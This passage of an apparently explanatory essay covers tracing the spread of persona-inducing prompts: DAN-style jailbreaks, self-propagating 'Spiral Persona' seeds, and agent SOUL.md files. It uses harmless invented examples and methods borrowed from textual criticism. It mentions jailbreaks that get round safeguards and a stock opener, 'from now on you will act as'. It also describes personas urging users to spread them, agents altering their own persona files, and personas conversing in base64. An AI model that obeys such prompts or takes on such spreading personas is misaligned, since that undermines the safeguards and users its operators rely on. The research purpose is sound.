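# Tracing how persona-inducing prompts spread and change across platforms and models

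## What persona-inducing prompts are and how they travel

A persona-inducing prompt is a text meant to make a language model take on a particular character. It can be anywhere from a line long to a whole file. People post these prompts on forums, paste them into their own chats, change a few words and post the result, and software agents now do some of this copying too. A prompt that has been copied and changed this way has ancestors and descendants, like a medieval manuscript or a chain letter. Scholars have long had ways of inferring which manuscript came from which, and the same reasoning can also be applied to prompts.

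In its first phase of training, a large language model learns to predict how documents such as novels, news reports and forum arguments continue. To do this well, it has to predict what very different people would write. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting model to an author with a large cast of characters. A second phase of training then refines one of these characters, the helpful "Assistant" that users of ChatGPT or Claude ordinarily meet. A persona is a recurring character, with its own voice and stated aims, that a model takes on in a conversation. Which persona appears depends heavily on the context, meaning all the text the model has when it writes: standing instructions from whoever runs the service (the "system prompt"), the user's messages, and the model's own earlier replies.

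Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested how far such text can move a model. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and asked three open models the same 240 questions under every prompt. Inside all three models, the roles differed mainly in their distance from the default Assistant. They concluded that training ties a model only loosely to that default. Models also drifted from it in some conversations without a role prompt, particularly when the user pressed the model to reflect on its own workings or was in emotional distress. A strange persona in a chat therefore does not prove that somebody pasted in a prompt.

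*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the prompt, which is a text, from the persona, which is a pattern of behaviour. An exact copy of a prompt may reproduce the persona only roughly. For *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), researchers collected 145,090 posts and comments from agents with assigned personas and trained a classifier to guess the persona from the text. With 43 personas to choose from, it was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance. This is good evidence that the personas show in the text, but the classifier was still wrong about two times in three, so a reply is a poor guide to the prompt behind it.

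### From role-play prompts to agent files

Most persona-inducing prompts are mundane, such as a request that the model act as a translator or a storyteller. The first family to attract wide attention was "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", which circulated in 2022 and 2023 and told ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules. A prompt that aims to get round a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak, and Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first large collection of them in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in existing datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, which they sorted into 131 groups. Of the 803 accounts that shared at least one jailbreak, 632 did so exactly once, while 28 accounts kept revising theirs for more than 100 days.

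A seed is a short persona-inducing prompt that people pass around to call up a type of persona in other people's chats. A spore is a longer file that records one specific persona so that its owner can restart it later or on another model. People usually make spores for private use, and only some owners publish them. Both terms come from Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez describes most seeds as jailbreak-like texts with a persona attached, but the purpose of a seed is the character itself, whereas DAN's character was mostly a means to get forbidden answers.

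The newest kind of persona-inducing prompt is loaded from a file, so users don't have to paste it in. It is used with AI agents, which are models running inside programs that let them use files, tools and websites, often for days. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, keeps a folder of plain text files for each agent. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, every session starts by loading SOUL.md, which holds persona, tone and boundaries, and AGENTS.md, which holds operating rules. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* describes another agent program that also takes the agent's identity from a file called SOUL.md, so a persona written for one program can probably be used in the other with little editing. Agents can also rewrite these files. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), which varied only SOUL.md in one of its experiments, removed each agent's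 permission to edit its own copy because an agent's personality had drifted in an earlier case.

### Lopez's survey

Most of what is known about seeds and spores in real use comes from Adele Lopez, who set out to study chatbot-related psychosis and read "hundreds if not thousands" of accounts, mostly on Reddit, by hand and without AI help. Few of the accounts involved psychosis. Lopez much more often found a type of persona that claimed to be self-aware, wrote at length about spirals and recursion, and encouraged its user to bring about more such personas. Lopez named these "Spiral Personas".

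Lopez found almost nothing that matched the pattern before January 2025, then a few cases over three months, then a surge at the start of April. The great majority of cases began in ChatGPT with GPT-4o. OpenAI had released that model in May 2024, so the release alone cannot explain the timing. Lopez suspects an update of 27 March. The 28 April version, which many people blamed for its flattery, came too late to have started the surge. The 10 April feature that let ChatGPT draw on past chats also came too late, though by a smaller margin. Lopez's argument is reasonable, but it rests only on timing.

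The survey arranges a typical case by month:

- In April the user reports that their AI has "awakened".
- In May the user introduces the persona on Reddit, usually with a manifesto that the model wrote, and the two become a "dyad".
- June brings a project, such as spreading seeds, founding a forum or campaigning for AI rights.
- By July some accounts post almost nothing except model-written text, and personas hold long exchanges with each other through their users.
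- In August, after OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o, many accounts drift back to their old interests.

Lopez warns that the timing varied widely and that the order is partly a storytelling convenience. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 restatement, Lopez said that about 30% of cases reached a project. Most seeds and published spores come from projects, so most cases would leave little material for building a family tree.

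It is less clear how often a seed started a case. According to the survey, users had often begun with one in the few transcripts available. According to the restatement for CivAI, the behaviour usually appears spontaneously. Both can be true, since the people who publish transcripts may be the same people who collect seeds, but assuming that every persona came from a prompt will produce false links when tracing how prompts spread.

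In comments below the survey, Lopez estimated that 2,000 to 10,000 people had been affected, but was "not at all confident" in that figure. Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit, and seen more not yet written down, after searching about half of one list of relevant communities. A reader objected that most people post little or nothing online. The total could be upwards of a million if affected people post as little as everyone else, but a few thousand is about right if the personas turn quiet people into posters. Perhaps 30% of the accounts were new, and some of the others had long been dormant, which favours the lower figure, though a survey of posts cannot count people who never posted.

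The survey has other weak points. One observer chose and described the cases, and no second reader checked either step. The material is public posts, which show the end of a conversation but rarely the beginning. The survey may also be partly circular. Lopez calls certain alchemical symbols a good tell for this sort of persona, and if the symbols helped to identify the accounts, we would expect those accounts to be full of them. Other readers disputed the starting date. One saw likely precursors in Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and in later experiments with models talking to each other. Lopez replied that the life-cycle with a human user is what's new, and that some of its ingredients may be older.

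*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (May 2026), a blog essay, offers the most careful criticism. It praises Lopez's cataloguing as work nobody else had done at this depth, but disputes the inferences. Many personas use the word "ache" for the lack of continuity between chats. Lopez thought this might be a sign of real experience, but left open whether the word had spread by copying. The essay replies that agreement between personas counts as evidence only when they could not have copied from each other. These personas learned from largely the same training text, and their users then cross-posted the results. The essay also objects that Lopez treats the persona as the agent and the model as closer to a carrier. Since one model started most of the cases, it argues, the model must be doing a large part of the selecting.

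Both objections seem right, and they matter for tracing. Lopez found users who were upset that insights they had reached with their AI seemed to have been leaked, copied or stolen. Copying would explain this, but it would be equally well explained by the same model giving each of them the same insight. Another reader of the survey compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without passing on much information. By this analogy, the persona may be latent in the model, and the seed only triggers it.

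The essay proposes two tests. The easier one is to ask models that predate the boom neutral questions about the gap between chats. The harder one is to train two otherwise identical models, one with and one without the Spiral material posted after April 2025, and compare their answers. Either test could help distinguish the influence of spreading Spiral texts from that of something older. The models' answers still wouldn't be independent evidence, because all the models would share the rest of their training text.

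### The channels and what each leaves behind

*Persona Parasitology* (2026), an essay that applies the biology of parasites to these cases, argues that the pattern of information is what reproduces and that the persona is more like a symptom. It lists four routes of transmission: a user's continuing relationship with a persona, public posting, training data, and exchange between AIs. Grouping these routes by the traces they leave makes it easier to reconstruct a prompt's history.

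Copying and pasting is the oldest and best-documented way these prompts spread. One Reddit user joked, in a comment that CivAI reproduces, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". A post records the exact wording, an account name and a date, but seldom the source. The poster may have taken the text from a forum, a private message or their own chat. Deleting a post can also remove the only link between two others.

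Chat services also let a user publish a whole conversation at a web address. These links are useful because they show the prompt and the reply together and in order, which forum posts almost never do. They can still mislead, because saved memories, custom instructions and earlier chats all shape the replies. Lopez says these influences make it difficult to interpret even the one transcript that seemed to tell a complete story.

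Somebody writes a custom chatbot's instructions once, and other people then talk to the chatbot. OpenAI began letting its users make custom chatbots in November 2023, and they had published more than three million by the following January. Character.ai, an older service, works the same way. Visitors see a name, a description and the replies, but the instructions can stay hidden. If they do, the public trace consists of a listing page with the creator's name and whatever the chatbot's users post elsewhere. Lopez later tentatively traced one seed to the community around one such chatbot.

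Agents can pass text to each other without a person in between. In experiments for *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had agents spread ideas by message and saw the recipients write them into memory files, which outlast the resets that clear an agent's context. Such exchanges happen in public on Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents that opened in January 2026. Anyone can read the agents' posts there, but their persona files sit on their owners' machines and can't be read from the platform (*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, 2026). *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that agents with Moltbook installed fetch an instruction file from its server every 30 minutes and carry it out, so one edit to that file reaches all of them at once. A family tree of prompts would show such an edit as a single parent with thousands of direct children.

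The owner's machine may hold the fullest record of any channel. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists what OpenClaw leaves on disk: the persona files, session transcripts, the model and version in use, and an entry whenever the model changes mid-session. OpenClaw recommends keeping the folder under version control, which would preserve each saved wording in order, but it also recommends keeping the folder private. After its first run, a new agent deletes the file that set it up.

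Training data is the slowest channel and leaves the least evidence. People post texts, a company collects them, and a later model learns from them. The Sydney persona is the standard example. Its original instructions leaked in 2023, and *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) tested twelve models by having them write stories under three conditions: no system prompt, the leaked instructions, and one short sentence telling the model that it is Sydney. The short sentence doesn't describe the persona, so if it calls up the character, the description must already be in the model, and the chat contains no copy to trace. The remaining evidence is circumstantial and consists of the model's training cutoff date and proof that the text was public before then. Lopez found that many of the manifestos have the stated purpose of reaching future models this way.

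### Copies, variants and the family tree

A copy is one surviving instance of a prompt, posted or stored in one place. Textual critics, who reconstruct the history of texts from their surviving manuscripts, call it a "witness". A variant is one distinct wording, which may exist in many identical copies. A family tree, or stemma, is a diagram showing which copies descend from which. Suppose a search turns up five copies of an invented prompt:

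| Copy | Where and when | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | forum, 2 May | You are Marta, a retired baker. Keep answers short and mention bread once. |
| B | chat server, 4 May | You are Marta, a retired baker. Keep answers short and mention bread once. |
| C | forum, 9 May | You are Marta, a retired banker. Keep answers short and mention bread once. |
| D | prompt website, 15 May | You are Marta, a retired banker from Leeds. Keep answers short and mention bread once. |
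| E | personal page, 20 May | You are Marta, a retired banker. Keep answers short, mention bread once and never use exclamation marks. |

There are five copies here and four variants, since A and B are identical. The simplest tree is this:

```
baker wording (A, B)
  └─ banker wording (C)
       ├─ adds "from Leeds" (D)
       └─ adds a rule on exclamation marks (E)
```

"Baker" probably came first, because someone inventing a banker from scratch would have no reason to ask her to bring up bread. D and E share the slip, and each has an addition that the other lacks, so both probably descend from a "banker" version with neither addition. C has the wording that version would have had, but it may not be the ancestor, since other copies with the same wording may have been deleted. The order of A and B is also unclear from the wording. B may be a copy of A, or A may be a late posting of a prompt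 that had been on the chat server for weeks.

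## Collecting the copies, and what the missing ones do to the picture

Marta's family tree was easy to draw because the five copies were already collected and dated. For a real prompt, somebody first has to find the copies, decide which ones belong together and estimate how many are missing. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix because later analysis can't recover copies that nobody saved.

### What to record for each copy

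The exact text matters most, including characters that a reader can't see. Phones often turn straight quotation marks into curly ones. Some emoji carry an invisible character that selects the colour version, and some programs drop it. These details don't change how a prompt reads, so people seldom notice or correct them, and two copies that share an odd one may well be related. Screenshots don't preserve these details. One source for Shen and colleagues' jailbreak collection consists of 50 prompts that software extracted from images on Twitter and Reddit, and such software adds spelling mistakes.

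A full record for copy C, the forum post of 9 May, might look like this:

| What to record | Invented entry | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact text | Raw file, with emoji, spaces and line breaks intact | Shows small accidents of copying |
| Time of posting | 9 May, 14:02 UTC | Limits the possible order of copies |
| Time of collection, and any "edited" mark | 3 June, edited | Warns that the wording may be newer than the post |
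| Platform and place | Forum, prompt-swapping board | Shows movement between communities |
| Account | Code number 0417 | Links several posts by one person |
| Link to a parent | "Found this on the chat server" | Direct evidence of copying |
| Model named | "Works on GPT-4o" | Shows where the poster had tried it |
| Search that found it | "mention bread once" | Shows how the search may have biased the sample |

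Many sites let people edit a post without changing its date, so a post dated May can contain wording from June. An archive that saved the post soon after it appeared is better evidence than the live page. Shen and colleagues took their Reddit posts from two such archives, Pushshift and Arctic Shift.

The model listed with a prompt is also only what the poster reported. FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website, required people to choose a model when they uploaded a prompt, and about 90% of the jailbreaks there were labeled GPT-3.5. Other people may have used the same text with other models. Recording a code number instead of the account name is enough to show that two copies came from one person, without identifying people who now regret the post.

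Few published collections keep all of this. JailbreakDB, introduced in *SoK* (2025), holds 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, but none of its five columns gives a date, an account or a parent prompt. The "source" column may name a dataset or an attack method rather than the place where someone posted the prompt. The collection could show that a variant exists but would be little help in tracing its origin.

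Dataset cleaning also often removes duplicates. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) catalogued 129 datasets and cleaned the ones it analysed, removing duplicates from at least one. This makes sense for studying the range of prompts people write, but duplicates are the copies needed to trace how a prompt spread. Without them, researchers cannot tell a variant that one person posted from one that a thousand people reposted.

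WildChat is more useful, although it records the prompts people used, not how those prompts circulated. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) describes it as a million conversations with a ChatGPT-based chatbot, each with a timestamp and a scrambled form of the user's IP address. A researcher could search it for a known seed and see when people pasted it in, including people who never posted about it. But these users had all agreed to be recorded, and someone who wanted to keep a persona private would probably have chatted elsewhere.

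### Grouping copies by their wording

A search for Marta will return copies of her prompt, unrelated prompts about bakers, and posts that only discuss her. Comparing the wording by computer is a good first way to sort them. The standard method comes from *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (Broder, Glassman and colleagues, 1997), which sorted 30 million web documents into groups of near-duplicates. It ignores capitals and formatting and lists every run of consecutive words of a fixed length in each document, so that each run overlaps the next. The similarity of two texts is the number of different runs that appear in both, divided by the number of different runs in the two texts combined. It ranges from 0 (no runs in common) to 1 (the same runs).

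Here are two invented sentences, compared by runs of four words:

- You are Marta, a retired baker who keeps her answers short.
- You are Marta, a retired banker who keeps her answers short.

| In both | Only with "baker" | Only with "banker" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| you are marta a | marta a retired baker | marta a retired banker |
| are marta a retired | a retired baker who | a retired banker who |
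| who keeps her answers | retired baker who keeps | retired banker who keeps |
| keeps her answers short | baker who keeps her | banker who keeps her |

Each sentence has eight runs. They share four, and there are twelve distinct runs in total, so the similarity is 4/12, or 0.33. That is low for two sentences that differ by one letter, because the changed word is in the middle and appears in four runs. Replacing "short" with "brief" at the end of the first sentence would change only one run, so the similarity between the two versions would be 7/9, or 0.78.

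The method works better on longer texts. In a prompt of 200 words, one changed word in the middle leaves 193 shared runs out of 201, a similarity of 0.96. Most spores are long enough for this, but many seeds aren't. For short texts it is better to count the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. The two Marta sentences are one insertion apart, a similarity of about 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shen and colleagues used this kind of measure. It is slower because the computer has to compare every pair, but their 1,405 jailbreaks make fewer than a million pairs. The 30 million web documents would have needed about a quadrillion comparisons, so Broder and colleagues compared only documents that shared at least one run.

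A second score from the 1997 paper, called "containment", is useful for prompts inside longer texts. People often post a prompt with an introduction and sample replies, and the extra wording lowers the similarity. Containment divides the number of shared runs by the number in the shorter text alone. If someone reposts the baker sentence and adds "Mention bread once", the new text has eleven runs, including all eight from the original. The similarity is 0.73, but the containment is 1, which correctly suggests that the new prompt contains all of the old one.

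The next step is to choose a threshold, link every pair that scores above it, and treat each connected set as a family. Version 1 and version 100 of a prompt may share hardly a phrase and still belong to the same family, because each version resembles the next. A family tree needs these chains, but they also allow one text to join two families by mistake. If somebody pastes Marta's prompt and a prompt about a lighthouse keeper into a single post, that post will resemble both and merge their families. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) found fused texts of this kind among Facebook posts, which they also grouped by similarity before looking for each copy's parent.

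Stock phrases cause false links too. Broder and colleagues ignored any run of words that appeared in more than 1,000 documents, since software had generated most of these. Thousands of unrelated prompts similarly share openings such as "from now on you will act as". It makes sense to drop such runs before scoring, then read a sample of the pairs just above and just below the threshold.

No threshold is right for every collection. Shen and colleagues settled on 0.5 by trial, then used an algorithm that divides a network into densely linked groups, which makes it somewhat less likely that a single bridging text will merge two families. They found 131 families, but a different threshold would have given a different number. Repeating the grouping at two or three thresholds takes little work, and a conclusion that holds at only one of them is unreliable.

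### When a model rewords the text

All these scores depend on people copying words. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to paraphrase Marta's prompt and posts the result: "Take on the role of Marta, who used to run a bakery, and reply briefly." This version descends directly from the baker sentence and would produce much the same character, but the two share no run of four words, so their similarity score is 0.

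Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. Alethea sells software that detects coordinated accounts, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. It identified a network of at least 400 accounts on X that together posted about 390 political replies a day. The replies kept using the same few adjectives, such as "honest" and "transparent" for the White House press secretary, but the phrasing changed each time. Alethea's matching tool easily flags accounts that post identical text, but the varied wording made the wider network harder to detect, and Alethea had to rely mainly on the accounts' attributes and behaviour.

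The report gives no figure for how many links the tool missed, and nobody outside the network knows its true extent. The evidence that a model wrote the posts is mostly indirect. The strongest evidence is a stray error message from one account, which Alethea reproduced word for word using Google's Gemini. Still, the main claim is very plausible because it follows from how text matching works.

If Alethea is right, somebody gave a model an instruction that the public never saw, and the model produced hundreds of posts in response, so the posts didn't descend from one another. A program that builds trees from wording would still arrange them as parents and children, because some happen to be more alike than others. The manifestos that personas write for their users could mislead a researcher in the same way.

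Software can also compare texts by meaning. This would probably match the reworded Marta prompt to the original, but it would also match it to many other prompts about retired bakers. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks landed close to ordinary role-play prompts because both ask a model to play a character. A match in meaning is a reason to look for better evidence, such as a link, a date or an arbitrary detail. If the reworded prompt also asked for exactly one mention of bread, a common origin would be much more likely. Links that rest only on meaning should have their own label in the data so that nobody mistakes them for links based on wording.

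### What the dates from 2023 show

The collection by Shen and colleagues is probably still the best record of prompts moving between platforms. It covers ChatGPT's first year, and platforms have changed a lot since, so it is best read as history. Its 14 sources were three Reddit communities, six Discord servers, three websites and two ready-made datasets.

Families of jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites last, on average 23 days after the first sighting. The earliest copy from the original DAN family appeared on 8 January 2023 in a Reddit community for sharing prompts, and variants followed in other communities about a month later. The pattern weakened from September 2023, when the websites began to supply about three quarters of new jailbreaks. Two of the later families appeared only on FlowGPT.

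These are the dates when prompts were first seen, not when they were written. DAN was already circulating in 2022, but the collection has nothing from the largest ChatGPT community on Reddit before February 2023. The real lag could be longer than 23 days if the first copies of some families appeared in Discord servers outside the sample, or shorter if websites had removed some early uploads.

Watching only one platform can make a prompt family look months younger than it is. The family that Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy" began on Discord, and its known copies date from 3 April to 9 September 2023. It took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Someone watching only the websites would have dated its start to late July, and someone watching only Reddit to late August, about two weeks before the last known copy. The delay seems to have been deliberate, since people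 on Discord had asked others not to repost the prompts publicly, for fear of detection.

Shen and colleagues also report that families with more than nine prompts spread across seven sources and lasted 208 days, whereas smaller ones reached two sources and lasted 42 days. They suggest that effective prompts get shared more widely. That may be so, but some of the difference in lifespan would appear even if all the families had lasted equally long, because a family with few known copies tends to look short-lived. Suppose two families both circulate for 200 days, with copies surviving from random dates. If two copies survive from one family, they will be about 67 days apart on average. If thirty survive from the other, the average gap between the first and last will be about 187 days.

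*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) is a newer but small collection of 198 items, gathered from online communities between January and May 2025 with software that could monitor Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X. Its records are much richer than the 2023 ones, with 47 fields for each item, including its timing and the reactions to it. However, the software searched for known keywords, prioritized Reddit threads with many comments relative to their votes, and removed duplicates, so it would tend to miss quiet posts, new vocabulary and plain reposts. It doesn't replace the older collection for measuring how long a prompt takes to move between platforms.

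### How missing copies change the shape of a tree

Users delete posts they regret, and moderators delete whole threads. Websites also go inactive. JailbreakChat, one of the sources from 2023, stopped updating that May. The Discord servers in that collection all came from a public directory, so it missed any server whose owner never listed it there. Some copies are public, but an ordinary search can't read them, such as the exchange between two personas in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that was almost entirely in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

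Such losses aren't random, because the first drafts of a prompt are often in private chats or small servers, while the public copies tend to be later and more polished. Collectors can add to this bias by starting with popular prompts. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) assembled 1,309 system prompts from nine sources and chose its GitHub collections by their number of stars. That suited a study of what influences the community, but a family tree built from such a sample would consist mainly of successful variants, with few failed ones for comparison.

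It is hard to know how missing copies affect a prompt's tree, because nobody has a complete tree for comparison. E-mail petitions are a good parallel, and researchers have debated the question over several rounds there. Each recipient added a name to the bottom of the list and forwarded the letter to friends, so one surviving copy shows everybody on the path back to the person who started it, including people who never made their own copy public.

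Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2008), in *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data*, searched mailing-list archives for a petition against the Iraq war and found 637 copies with different lists of names. Where two lists agree up to a certain name and then differ, the letter must have branched at that person. But the lists were messy because people had swapped blocks of names, pasted a block in twice, or added the names of politicians. When Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg drew an arrow from each name to the one below it, they got 19,784 arrows between 19,302 names, which is 483 too many for a tree. They counted how many copies supported each arrow and computed the tree with the most total support.

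After some pruning, the resulting tree had 18,119 people. The median signer was 288 steps from the start, no generation had more than 82 people, and 94% of the signers had exactly one person directly below them. We wouldn't expect this shape from a letter that people sent to many friends at once. When Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg simulated ordinary forwarding on a real network of 4.4 million bloggers, the median depth was 5 and the largest generation had 9,625 people.

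They explained the shape by how people use e-mail. Some recipients answer within minutes and others after weeks, and some reply to the whole group instead of forwarding the letter to new people, so a circle of friends may sign one after another on a single growing list. When the simulation included both habits, with about 95% of participants replying to the group, it produced long, thin trees like the real one.

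Two years later, Golub and Jackson's *Using selection bias to explain the observed structure of Internet diffusions* (2010) showed that a much simpler process gives the same shape. In their simulation, everyone who signs sends the letter to 30 new people, each with the same small chance of signing, so that a signer produces very slightly less than one new signer on average. Most such letters die out quickly and "have virtually no chance of being observed" (quoted in Good Authority's *Selection bias in the study of chain emails*, 2010). Golub and Jackson looked only at the rare survivors, and only at the parts of them that a few posted copies would reveal. They generated 10,000 of these partial trees and compared them with the tree of another petition from the 2008 study, one about funding for public broadcasting. The simulated trees had about the same depth and width as the real one, and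 almost exactly the same share of people with one child.

A small example shows why branches disappear. Suppose a signer has three children, and each child's branch has a 10% chance of including a publicly posted copy. The chance that exactly one branch is visible is 24.3%, and the chance that two or three are visible is 2.8%. So when any of the branches are visible, we see only one about 90% of the time.

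Kleinberg, Chierichetti and Liben-Nowell, two of whom were the original researchers, took the next step in *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations*. They proved that when few people post their copies, nearly any tree looks long and thin, provided there is some limit on how many children one person can have. Every end point of the visible tree is a posted copy, since otherwise nobody would see it, and a tree always has fewer forks than end points. When few people post, there are few end points and so few forks. But each posted copy carries a long list of names, and nearly everyone on those lists will appear to have one child.

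They also estimated the size of the hidden tree. The 557 people at the end points are visible only because they posted, so counting them would exaggerate how often people post. The other 17,562 are visible because somebody below them posted, and 63 of them also posted, or about 1 in 279. If that rate holds for everyone, the 620 posted copies imply about 173,000 signers, nearly ten times as many as the visible tree contains. The estimate assumes that people decide independently whether to post and are all equally likely to do so, which is surely not quite true of mailing list members.

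This count is also a problem for the 2008 explanation. Its simulation matched the petition best when about 22% of signers posted their copy, but the rate among the 17,562 was about 0.4%. Golub and Jackson's explanation therefore looks better insofar as the two compete. Group replies may still have happened, but the shape of the tree is weak evidence for them.

Prompts are harder to trace than petitions because an ordinary copy doesn't list its previous owners. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their method still works on letters that preserve only the most recent names, provided there are enough of them. At the Iraq petition's posting rate, each letter would need hundreds. A prompt usually credits one earlier poster or none. The closest equivalent to a signature list is the saved history of an agent's persona file, which covers only the changes made on one machine.

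Missing copies therefore distort a tree of prompts differently from the petition's tree, which looked long and thin because of its hidden signers. In a tree of prompts, the hidden steps between two surviving copies disappear. If a text passes through twenty people unchanged before somebody edits it, and only the first and last copies survive, the tree will show a single step with a change. A mutation rate calculated from those two copies would be 100%, although only one of the 21 copying events introduced a change. If several people made one edit each and the intermediate copies are missing, one person will seem to have rewritten the prompt.

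Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how many copies are missing. Suppose a search of forums finds 60 copies of Marta's prompt, a search of web archives finds 50, and 20 of the copies turn up in both. The archive search found a third of the forum copies. If it found a third of all copies, there are 150, of which the two searches together found 90. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method usually underestimates the number of copies of a text, because both searches find popular copies more easily and neither can reach a private server.

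### Searching by a known marker

Distinctive symbols make searching much easier. The alchemical triangles that Lopez noticed in the writing of Spiral Personas are rare elsewhere, so a search for them should bring up plenty of relevant posts and not too much else. The trouble is that it can only bring up posts that still have the symbols. Suppose that somebody adds a bread emoji to Marta's prompt, and that its real history goes like this:

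```
no emoji (2 May)
  └─ adds bread emoji (6 May)
       ├─ keeps emoji (12 May)
       │    └─ keeps emoji (18 May)
       └─ loses emoji (14 May)
            ├─ Spanish translation (20 May)
            └─ adds "from Leeds" (25 May)
```

A search for the emoji finds the copies of 6, 12 and 18 May. It misses the original, so the family seems to begin four days late, with an author who only added the emoji to somebody else's text. It also misses the 14 May branch, including both of its descendants, so the prompt seems to have died out a week early. All the copies it finds have the emoji, so they can't show whether people tend to keep it or whether it helps the prompt survive. Lopez's survey may have the same problem with its symbols.

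Unusual symbols are also easy to lose. Some websites strip them, people who retype a prompt leave them off, and a model tidying the text may remove them. Lines of copies that have lost the symbols may differ in other ways from those that kept them. For example, they could be more common on platforms with strict formatting or among people who wanted the character without the mysticism.

Several searches, each on a different part of the text, work better than one, and their results can supply new search phrases. A search for "Mention bread once" would find the original and the copy with "from Leeds", but not the Spanish copy, which a researcher would have to find through a link, an account or a search in Spanish. Each record should therefore include the search that found the copy. A researcher can then estimate how often people drop the emoji by counting only the copies found by searches that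 didn't use it.

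## How textual critics infer which copy came from which

The differences between copies of a prompt are usually the best evidence of how the copies are related. Editors of ancient texts have long relied on this kind of evidence because they have little else. No Greek or Latin classic survives in its author's handwriting (Maas, *Textkritik*, 1927), so editors work from copies of copies, each containing the mistakes of the copy it was made from and usually some new ones.

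The standard method for inferring which copy came from which is named after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century classicist. Paolo Chiesa, in a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), argues that Lachmann deserves little of the credit. Many scholars developed the method over more than a century, and Lachmann's name stuck mainly because of his famous edition of the Roman poet Lucretius. Maas turned the method into a set of rules.

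Textual critics assume that copies with the same mistake probably inherited it from the same parent. "Mistake" or "error" here means any departure from the original wording, including a deliberate improvement. An editor compares all the copies, decides which wording is original wherever they differ, and groups the copies that share mistakes. The editor then sets aside copies that derive from other surviving copies and uses the rest to reconstruct their common ancestor.

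Maas assumed that every copyist worked from a single parent and made at least one change, but people who paste prompts often change nothing. If one copy is identical to its parent, the wording can't show which of the two a third copy came from, so it makes sense to include each distinct wording in the tree only once.

### Six copies of a lighthouse keeper

Here are six invented copies of a harmless prompt, all with different wordings:

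```
A
You are Osric Penhake, keeper of the lighthouse.
Your only company is a goat called Biscuit.
Mention her once in every reply.
Speak slowly and never say goodbye.
If asked who you are, answer "Penhale, of the light".

B
You are Osric Penhake, keeper of the lighthouse on Gannet Rock.
Your only company is a goat called Biscuit.
Mention her in every reply.
Speak slowly and never say goodbye.
If asked who you are, answer "Penhale, of the light".

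C
You are Osric Penhale, keeper of the lighthouse on Gannet Rock.
Mention her once in every reply.
Speak plainly and never say goodbye.
If asked your name, answer "Penhale, of the light".

D
You are Osric Penhale, keeper of the lighthouse on Gannet Rock.
Mention her once in every reply.
Speak plainly and never say goodbye.
If asked who you are, answer "Penhale".
End every reply with "Farewell, sailor".

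E
You are Osric Penhale, keeper of the lighthouse on Gannet Rock.
Mention her once in every reply.
Speak plainly.
If asked who you are, answer "Penhale".
End every reply with "Farewell, sailor".

F
You are Osric Penhake, keeper of the lighthouse on Gannet Rock.
Your only company is a goat called Biscuit.
Mention her in every reply.
Speak plainly and never say goodbye.
If asked who you are, answer "Penhale".
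End every reply with "Farewell, sailor".
```

They differ in nine places. The last column gives the verdicts that the rest of the derivation supports:

| Place | One wording | Other wording | Secondary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name in the first line | "Penhale": C, D, E | "Penhake": A, B, F | "Penhake" |
| "on Gannet Rock" | present: B, C, D, E, F | missing: A | missing |
| Goat line | present: A, B, F | missing: C, D, E | missing |
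| "once" | present: A, C, D, E | missing: B, F | missing |
| Way of speaking | "slowly": A, B | "plainly": C, D, E, F | unclear |
| "and never say goodbye" | present: A, B, C, D, F | missing: E | missing |
| Question | "who you are": A, B, D, E, F | "your name": C | "your name" |
| Answer | "Penhale, of the light": A, B, C | "Penhale": D, E, F | "Penhale" |
| Farewell | absent: A, B, C | present: D, E, F | present |

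### Deriving the tree by hand

C, D and E have no line about the goat, yet they still instruct the model to mention "her". Hardly anyone would write a prompt that way from scratch, so somebody must have dropped the line. Nobody could have guessed the line from what was left, so A and B, which have it, can't descend from C, D or E. The simplest explanation is that C, D and E all descend from one lost copy without the line.

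A and B both have the goat line, but this doesn't show that they are closely related, because any faithful copy of the original would have it. The similarity scores used to collect a family of prompts count wording kept from the original in full, so they are a poor guide to the branches within that family.

The misspelt name is better evidence for grouping A and B. Both have "Penhake" in the first line and "Penhale" in the last, so "Penhake" looks like a slip (K is next to L on most keyboards). Two people are unlikely to have made the same typo in the same place independently. B could not have got "on Gannet Rock" from A, which lacks it, and A could not have got "once" from B, which lacks that. A and B are therefore probably siblings, copied from a lost parent that had the misspelling.

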